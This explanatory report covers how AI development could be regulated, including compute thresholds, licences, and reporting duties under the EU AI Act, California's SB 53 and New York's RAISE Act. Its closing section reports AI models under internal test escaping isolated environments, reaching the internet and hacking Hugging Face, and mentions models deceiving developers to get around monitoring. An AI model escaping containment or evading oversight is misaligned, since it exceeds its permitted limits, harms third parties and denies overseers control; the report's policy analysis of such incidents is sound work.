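# Can AI development be regulated? Licences, compute limits, kill switches, reporting and private research

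## How AI is developed and what a rule could act on

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows written instructions. Almost all of today's leading models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Developers set the weights in a training run, which performs a vast amount of computation on a vast amount of text, images and other data. Anyone who has the weights afterwards can run the model and alter it.

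Regulators usually deal with a product once it exists. They bar the sale of goods that fail a standard, or the courts make the manufacturer pay for the harm. A government can treat AI that way too, but it can also try to govern how people build AI in the first place. The main options are these:

- A reporting duty obliges a developer to tell an authority something, though the developer needs no permission to go on.
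- A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before an activity begins, such as training a large model or releasing it.
- Reviews and export orders can hold a model back under powers that a government already has, without a licensing law.
- A compute cap limits the amount of calculation ("compute") that a developer may use, either absolutely or without permission.
- Chip tracking tells an authority who holds the specialised chips and, in the more ambitious versions, what those chips are computing.
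- A kill switch is a tested means of stopping a model, a training run or a set of chips on command.
- Network isolation keeps a model on machines with no internet connection, or a restricted one, during training or testing.
- A ban on private research would forbid some or all AI work outside government.

Most of these rules would apply only above a measured threshold, so that small projects can carry on as before.

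### From research to use

A rule can apply to any stage of a model's life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists six stages, from collecting data to monitoring a finished product. A slightly different division is more useful for regulation because it treats the experiments before a training run and the company's own use of the model afterwards as separate stages.

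Developers start by researching methods, trying out network designs, data mixtures and training recipes to find what is worth doing at full scale. At the companies for which figures exist, this exploration takes most of the research budget for compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share that went to the final runs behind released models: 9.6% for OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These estimates cover only three companies, have wide margins of error and measure spending in dollars. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. Still, a rule that applied only to final training runs would not cover most of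 this spending.

The main training run, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as often the most compute-intensive and data-intensive stage. It is also the most conspicuous stage, and it happens before there is a finished model to misuse or steal, so it is an obvious stage to regulate.

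Further training (post-training, or fine-tuning) turns the raw model into something useful. Developers show it worked examples from a narrower field, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. This takes less compute than pre-training, but capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. One technique, distillation, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned a capable student this way for about $10,000. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier (the most capable models of the day), but it can spread frontier capabilities to people who could never have paid for the original training run.

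The company can then use the model internally, before any customer has access to it or without ever selling it. Outsiders know very little about this stage.

Companies release models in two main ways. They can keep the weights and sell access over the internet through an application programming interface (API), or they can publish the weights for anyone to download. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which 45 were released with API access. The difference matters greatly for enforcement because a company can withdraw an API quickly, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been downloaded. Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models.

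After a model is released, other users build products on it, run it privately or retrain it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, judged in 2025 that frontier capabilities were likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, because open models that fit on a personal computer were so close behind frontier models.

### Why regulators look at compute

A model has three technical inputs, which skilled people combine: data, algorithms (the methods, written as code) and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the first full case for regulating compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), though they credit Tim Hwang with pointing to the idea in 2018. Several of them, including Sastry, worked at OpenAI, which such rules would cover.

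The case for regulating compute begins with its importance to AI development. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Developers paid for this growth because a model's score on its training task improves predictably with more compute, though particular skills arrive less predictably. But not every important advance has required more compute. The transformer, the network design behind most leading models, came out of research that used about as much data and compute as earlier work, so a rule on large training runs would not have affected it.

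The other half of the case is that compute is easier to govern than the alternatives. Sastry and colleagues rated each input, and the finished model, on four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
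| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the judgements of people arguing for compute governance, and each "High" in the compute column needs some qualification.

Compute is detectable because large-scale training needs thousands of chips together, along with power and cooling for them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks such sites through satellite images and permits. The largest it lists has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s (the NVIDIA chip used as a common unit for these counts) and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. But finding a site does not show what its chips are being used for. Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a building full of AI chips may well be used for something other than frontier development. Techniques for spreading one training run over several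 sites have also made some developers less dependent on big central clusters.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because once a dataset or paper is on the internet, copying it costs almost nothing. Governments can also control access to chips through the companies that rent them out. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Those companies could turn customers away or report them.

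Compute is harder to quantify than it looks. Anyone can count chips and look up their speed, but working out how much compute went into a particular model is harder, and Sastry and colleagues concede that measures of it are not fully standardised. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that companies do not always track the exact figure, and that a developer could claim that the compute was spread over several models or that much of it was wasted. A training total also leaves out inference, the compute used to run the model afterwards, which now accounts for a growing part of what models can do.

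The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, and Stanford HAI found this was still true in 2026. Chip design is less concentrated. NVIDIA's chips supply a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon provide much of the rest with their own chips. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies owned 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

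A government could still leave development unregulated and regulate only how people use the models. Sastry and colleagues expect any regime to include rules on use, but think such rules are insufficient for the most severe risks. One copy of a model may run on only a few dozen chips, so after a leak or an open release no authority could find every copy. Harm can also occur far from where the model runs, for example if someone uses it to design a pathogen. And a company could create serious risks through internal use alone. Those risks might be worse, because a model inside the company might have access to private code and its own weights.

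The point about copies is strong for open or stolen weights but much weaker for a model that stays behind an API, where the developer can monitor users and cut off their access. The point about internal use is harder to answer, because a rule that takes effect at release doesn't cover a model that is never released.

### From GPU-hours to FLOP

Laws and proposals usually state the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Engineers and accountants tend to think in GPU-hours, one chip working for one hour. The conversion is simple:

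FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed (FLOP per second) × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. For the H100, NVIDIA lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. That figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Without this shortcut, the peak is half as high, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, one H100 does 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. The costs below use Denain and Wu's assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

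| Size of run | GPU-hours | What it takes | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7,000 | 8 chips for about five weeks | $10,000–21,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 70,000 | 8 chips for a year | $100,000–210,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | 29,000 chips for 100 days | $100–210 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 350 million | 145,000 chips for 100 days | $520 million–1.04 billion |

The bottom row is about the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI lists. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the 29,000 chips in the row above can draw about 20 megawatts, excluding cooling. Eight chips draw less than 6 kilowatts, which a house could supply.

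Almost no one can carry out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but such runs are no longer remarkable for the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. On the same assumptions, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under two days if OpenAI stopped serving customers and could keep every chip busy on one job.

The estimate depends on the 40% figure. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and less for reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that uses rewards. At 15%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 185 million GPU-hours instead of 70 million. The number format also matters, because an H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An inspector who knows only how many chips ran and for how long can calculate an upper limit on the FLOP, but needs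 the developer's own records for a closer estimate.

### Two slippery terms

Private research, broadly defined, is research by companies, universities or individuals outside government, whether or not they publish it. People who want to restrict or protect it often mean something narrower.

They may mean privately funded research, which produces nearly all leading AI models. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia. Banning such research would end frontier development or nationalise it. Or they may mean unpublished research. This overlaps only partly with privately funded research, since some companies publish their models' weights and a government laboratory can keep everything secret. Of the 95 models, 80 were released without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing basic facts such as the number of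 weights for several of their largest models.

The remaining meaning of private research is one person working at home, with a few chips of their own or a rented machine elsewhere. This is the eight-chip case. After a year of computing, that person would have done only a thousandth of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a rule aimed at the largest runs would not cover them. A rule that did cover them would also have to cover a very large number of other people.

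"Feasible" also has several meanings. A rule is technically enforceable if someone can detect a breach and stop it. It is lawful if it survives a challenge in court. It is within an agency's means if the agency has the staff, money and skill to apply it, and it is politically possible if a legislature will pass it and leave it in place. A rule can meet one of these tests and fail another. Searching every home computer for training code might catch some offenders, but courts in many countries would strike it down. Requiring every hobbyist to report every training run might be lawful, but no agency could read all the reports or find the people who sent none. Limits on the biggest data centres would be far easier to enforce than either, but the governments that would have to pass them have been spending heavily to expand computing capacity.

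Sastry and colleagues call compute governance feasible in the technical sense that society could monitor and restrict large-scale compute if it chose to. Their four properties support that claim, but do not establish whether such governance would be legal, affordable or politically possible. The technical claim also needs to be checked separately for each mechanism. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of policies that rely on controlling chips, concludes that these policies assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it.

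## Where regulation should start: telling frontier models from everyday machine learning

A spam filter learns from examples of junk mail, and a phone keyboard learns to guess the next word from text people have written. A chatbot's training begins with the same guessing task, on a vastly larger scale. So a law that defined AI by its training method would cover the keyboard as well as the chatbot.

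It would cover students too. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's leading model of 2019, at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Under the H100 assumptions above, that is about 1,400 GPU-hours, which a student could now rent for $2,100 to $4,200. GPT-4 has the same basic design, but training it took 10,000 times as much computation.

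California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, shows why it is difficult to write a definition that covers only frontier models. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an AI model as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A spam filter fits that definition, since it reads a message and moves it to another folder. The law then narrows its scope to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This excludes the spam filter but could still include a student's small language model, so legislators need a further criterion.

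### Five ways to draw the line

SB 53 also lists factors for judging such criteria. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, with the first report due by January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

A training-compute threshold covers any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. Developers plan large training runs long beforehand and know roughly how much compute each will use, so they can usually tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. This is harder for outsiders because many companies do not publish the figure. Epoch AI often has to infer it from benchmark scores (results on standard tests). When its researchers checked that method against models whose compute they knew,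 the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. They put Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an error of that size could mean its true figure is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

A financial threshold is based on a developer's revenue or its spending. Revenue is easy to verify because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors. But revenue doesn't measure AI development, and a bank whose only AI is a spam filter may earn more than most AI developers. Spending on training is closer to the activity that worries regulators, though someone must decide whether to count failed runs and discounted chips.

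A capability line covers models that can do some specified thing, such as breaking into a defended network unaided. Belfield accepts that this would be more direct than a compute line, but objects that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even deployed it, and by then somebody may have stolen it. A model's test results also depend on who runs the tests and how hard they try. The US government's benchmark is classified, so the public cannot check its results.

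Entity-based rules apply to a whole company. They may use a financial test to select companies, but the duties cover each company's security, research and internal use of AI, as well as the models it sells.

A use-based rule depends on what people do with a system, not how it was built. It can cover a tiny model that screens job applicants and exempt a huge one that writes poems. The EU's AI Act started out this way. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes the Act's original framework as context-specific and says the compute thresholds were added after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. According to the law firm Steptoe, amendments have postponed the original obligations for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, whereas the Commission has been able to enforce the later rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, the date reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand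 enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

### The lines in the law

The EU has two compute thresholds. The lower one helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose AI. The Act describes such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and performs a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, summarised in its *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose that figure because it is typical for a model with a billion weights and a large dataset.

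The 10²³ FLOP threshold is only indicative. The law firm Freshfields notes that a model limited to transcribing speech or sharpening images isn't covered even if it exceeds the threshold, while a smaller but unusually versatile model can be. The Commission's draft had set the threshold at 10²², which a hobbyist with eight chips could pass in about five weeks. A well-funded university group or a small company could still reach 10²³. The duties at this level mostly concern documentation and copyright, and free open-source models are exempt from some of them.

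The upper line identifies general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose providers must assess and reduce the dangers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* makes "high impact capabilities" the test and presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is therefore only evidence, though people often describe the line as a compute test. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the line, or of learning that it will. The provider may then argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

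The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission interprets "the market" widely, which narrows this exemption for private research. It includes internal use when that use is essential to a product or service for others, or when it affects people's rights. A company that ran its customer service on an unreleased model could therefore be covered.

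California's threshold is ten times higher, and its law, SB 53, has no procedure for arguing that a particular model is harmless. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, so a company can't stay under the threshold by relabelling the last part of its training. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have most of the duties.

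New York has copied these definitions after first trying others. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client note from the law firm Wiley. JD Supra describes a "large developer" under the first version as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. The amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, which, in the view of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, narrowed the group of companies with the heavier duties. The definitions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*.

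The amended bill on the New York State Senate website also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. California's definitions have no such exception. The exemption currently has little effect, since almost no university could pay for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### How many models and developers each line covers

The best public counts come from Epoch AI and date from mid-2025.

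| Line | Where it matters | Models above it, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU: indicates a general-purpose model | At least 324 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU: presumption of systemic risk | 33, from 12 developers |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York: frontier model | 2, from 2 developers |

The top figure, 324, comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and probably includes many uncertain cases. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and 126 more that might be. The 324 figure also doesn't account for the Commission's other condition, which concerns what a model can generate.

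Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it could not rule out that another 22 were too. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33. The other nine developers include the oil company Aramco and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Three of the 33 models generate video. The two models above 10²⁶ FLOP were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, an estimate that Epoch AI calls speculative.

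All of these numbers are now too low. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI counts a base model and its fine-tuned descendants as one, so a regulator that treated every variant separately would have many more to oversee.

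An agency's workload depends more on the number of developers than on the number of models, and there are far fewer developers. An office could plausibly get to know 12 companies, but it would struggle to examine 300 models separately, even if most came from the same few firms.

These counts also explain a dispute over the EU's figure. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to spare local firms, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that experts including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, and must do so under the Act when the state of the art requires it. But in April 2026 it had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

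Others want much lower thresholds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that authorities approve and monitor every training run above 10²² FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Since nobody knows how much training is dangerous, they prefer to err on the low side. At 10²², the hobbyist with eight chips would need a permit. The choice of threshold therefore depends partly on how bad one thinks it would be to miss a model, which can't be settled by counting models.

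### Hard cases

The table shows whether each criterion would cover four awkward cases. "Compute" here means a line at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Case | Compute | Revenue or spending | Tested capability | Entity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small biology model | No | Only if a rich firm made it | If someone tests it | Only if a covered firm made it | If the use is regulated |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | Rarely | Rarely | If someone tests it | The original developer, at most | If the use is regulated |
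| Model distilled from a larger one | No | Only if a rich firm made it | If someone tests it | Only if a covered firm made it | If the use is regulated |
| Rich firm's harmless model | If it is big | Yes | No | If the firm is covered | No |

**A small biology model.** Suppose a laboratory trains a model on DNA sequences and it is good at designing viruses. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none, so compute thresholds at that level would not cover it. It also does not meet the Commission's indicative criterion, because it generates neither language nor pictures. It may well be too specialised to count as a foundation model under California's SB 53, even though help with biological weapons is the first item in that law's list of catastrophic risks. Regulators could set a lower threshold for biology alone. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting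 threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Rules on use are probably more promising here, for example rules for companies that manufacture DNA to order, because a virus designed on a computer cannot infect anyone until someone makes it.

**A fine-tuned open-weight model.** Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who downloads a powerful model and trains away its safeguards becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a third is nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵, which would cost $13–26 million in rented computing. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, if the person cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. That would still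 cost $3.5–7 million. Removing safeguards takes far less compute, so the rule exempts nearly all fine-tuning, including the kind that regulators would most like to know about.

SB 53 probably has the same effect. Its compute total includes the original training run, so a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", and someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model has used very little. On this reading, a company that added 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to someone else's open model of 9 × 10²⁵ would not be a frontier developer, although the resulting model would exceed the 10²⁶ threshold. A court might read the clause differently.

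The original developer remains covered in both places, so the rules' effect depends mostly on its decision to publish the weights. The consequences of publishing come quickly because open-weight models are close behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed closed models by only six to seven months in cyber capability.

The $10,000 spent on the distilled DeepSeek student described above would buy at most about 10²² FLOP at the same rental prices, which is a tenth of the EU's lower threshold and a ten-thousandth of California's. An early New York bill defined "knowledge distillation", and the version the governor signed covered distilled models if their compute cost exceeded $5 million. That version would not have covered the student, since $10,000 is one five-hundredth of that amount. The amended law has no clause on distilled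 models.

Revenue alone would be a bad test, since it would cover every large bank, supermarket and airline that uses machine learning. California avoids this by applying its revenue test only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. A big firm could still train a harmless model large enough to cross it. In the EU, the firm could try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, though this would take some paperwork and time. In California, it would have to comply, but the law would mostly require it to publish documents explaining that the model posed little risk.

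Capable models can also fall below a compute threshold. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, which is half the EU's upper threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that rivalled much more expensive ones when it came out in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. An entity-based rule could cover gpt-oss-120B because OpenAI made it. It would cover DeepSeek-R1 only if DeepSeek met the rule's test and the regulator could reach a company in China.

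### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued for using compute as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and against using it alone to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. Defenders of compute thresholds do not generally claim that compute is a good measure of danger. Belfield's point about timing supports using it as a filter, since a developer knows the size of a run before it starts.

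Belfield also argues that the burden of regulation would be small. Only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year. Compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development, and developers below the threshold could carry on as before. He acknowledges that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if scaling stopped working or algorithms improved a great deal.

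Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, disputed that assumption, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number is likely to pick out the wrong models. The examples of the biology model and the $10,000 student support her argument, as does the growing share of progress that comes from post-training and from compute at the time of use. CERRE similarly criticises the EU's "unidimensional quantitative thresholds", which it considers a significant shift away from the Act's earlier approach. Another problem is how fast a fixed threshold becomes outdated as methods improve.

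I̶n̶ practice a filter can go wrong in two directions, and the remedies are unequal.

If a harmless model falls above the threshold, its developer loses some time and money, though in the EU it can ask to be exempted. A dangerous model below the threshold gets no scrutiny unless somebody notices it. The Commission's power to designate such a model is the right kind of answer to Hooker's objection, but the Commission or the scientific panel has to find the model first, which may be too late if its weights are open. California and New York have no equivalent power.

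Hooker's criticism is therefore strong against any law that treats compute as a complete test, but weaker against the filter that Heim and Koessler proposed. A filter that is easy to apply and excludes almost everybody is useful even if it is crude, provided that something else covers the dangerous models it misses. The EU comes closest to this two-stage design. In California, the companies handle the second stage themselves, since each large frontier developer must publish a framework that sets its own capability thresholds and explains how it tests for them.

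### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed basing the trigger for regulation on the developer rather than the model, for example on a company's annual spending on AI research and development. Much of what regulators worry about happens at the company level. Weak security, for instance, endangers every model on the same servers. A rule about finished models would miss internal use and the experiments that take up most research compute. Under a spending trigger, a company would also know whether it is covered without measuring each training run.

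The obvious objection to an entity-based rule is that it would miss dangers from outside the big companies, such as a biology laboratory, a person who strips safeguards from a downloaded model, or someone who distils a model cheaply. A high compute threshold has much the same problem. SB 53's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need more legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best if the worst risks appear first at the richest developers. That seems a fair description of the frontier today, but open models are six or seven months behind in cyber capability, so the risks may not be confined to those developers for very long.

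SB 53 is already a hybrid, because it uses compute to determine which developers it covers and revenue to determine how much they must do. Revenue is an odd test for the heavier duties. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train a model well above 10²⁶ FLOP and still avoid them, including the duty to assess the risks of using its models internally. New York's original test of $100 million in compute spending would have covered that company. The legislature dropped that test to match California, which makes compliance simpler for firms that operate in both states but leaves the same gap in both laws.

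## Mandatory reporting: what developers must disclose and whether it works

Nearly all the duties that California, New York and the EU attach to their thresholds require developers to disclose something to an authority or the public. Unlike a licence, these duties don't make the developer wait for approval. A report contains only what the company puts in it, whereas in an audit an outsider examines the company's records and systems. A company can also commit voluntarily to disclose the same things, but it can usually abandon that commitment without breaking the law.

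Reporting duties on AI come in four kinds:

- Notice of a large training run warns an authority that a powerful model may be coming.
- A published safety plan describes how a developer tests its models and what it will do about dangerous results.
- An incident report describes something that has gone wrong.
- A cloud provider's report covers what its customers do with rented chips.

### Notice of training runs

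The United States tried to require both notices of training runs and reports from cloud providers under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the run, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. In September 2024 the department proposed to collect the reports every quarter, but it had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok-3 came out a month later, the first of the two models that Epoch AI counted above 10²⁶ operations in mid-2025. The duty ended just as companies were starting to release models above the threshold, and there is little public evidence of whether the government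 learned anything useful from it.

The order also told the department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it either.

A cloud company's report could expose a developer that understated a training run, because the company has its own record of how many chips the developer rented and for how long. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so a rule that covered domestic customers would provide a check on both. It would do little about a company such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres. Rental records also don't show whether the customer trained one big model, ran fifty experiments or answered users' questions.

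### What California, New York and the EU require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, first requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety plan. This "frontier AI framework" must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it then takes, and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, which makes the company's own plan legally binding. SB 53 does not require developers to give notice of a training run.

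When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A frontier developer with less revenue publishes a much shorter report of seven items, such as the model's release date and the languages it supports.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is the only part of the law that gives the state regular information about unreleased models.

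Finally, every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents", but the definition is narrow. It covers four kinds of incident. One is harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Two others are stolen or altered weights and loss of control, but only if somebody dies or is injured. So if a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would probably not have to report it until someone got hurt. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

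The rules on incident reports compare as follows:

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
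| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since only companies with more than $500 million in revenue count as large. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a start-up that has trained a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

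The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" and any corrective measures. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear how severe an incident must be. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is more precise and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories also send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, a safety report on each model before it goes on the market.

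The EU can also do much more than California once a report arrives. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### What happened in 2026

California has no official count of incident reports yet. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* is due on 1 January 2027 and by law must be anonymised and aggregated.

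The year's best-known incident came in July, when OpenAI models under internal test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later.

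OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) describes the request in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The law would cover models still in training or evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This wording describes what went wrong in July far better than anything in the present definition.

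SB 53's publication duties have been easier for outsiders to use. In May, OpenAI published a framework that promised to give each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges at least three violations of the law. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older framework of its own, but the Midas Project objects that this framework has no assessment for loss of control.

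If a court agreed with the Midas Project and found three violations, the fines would total at most $3 million. Still, a small nonprofit with no access to OpenAI's systems could compare the company's promise with its releases because both were public. Unfortunately, holding companies to their own frameworks also means that vague frameworks are harder to violate.

California did take OpenAI to court, though by another route. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November the state sued for public nuisance and unfair competition, alleging at least 80 undisclosed loss-of-control incidents (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). It also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than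 blog posts, other public information and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

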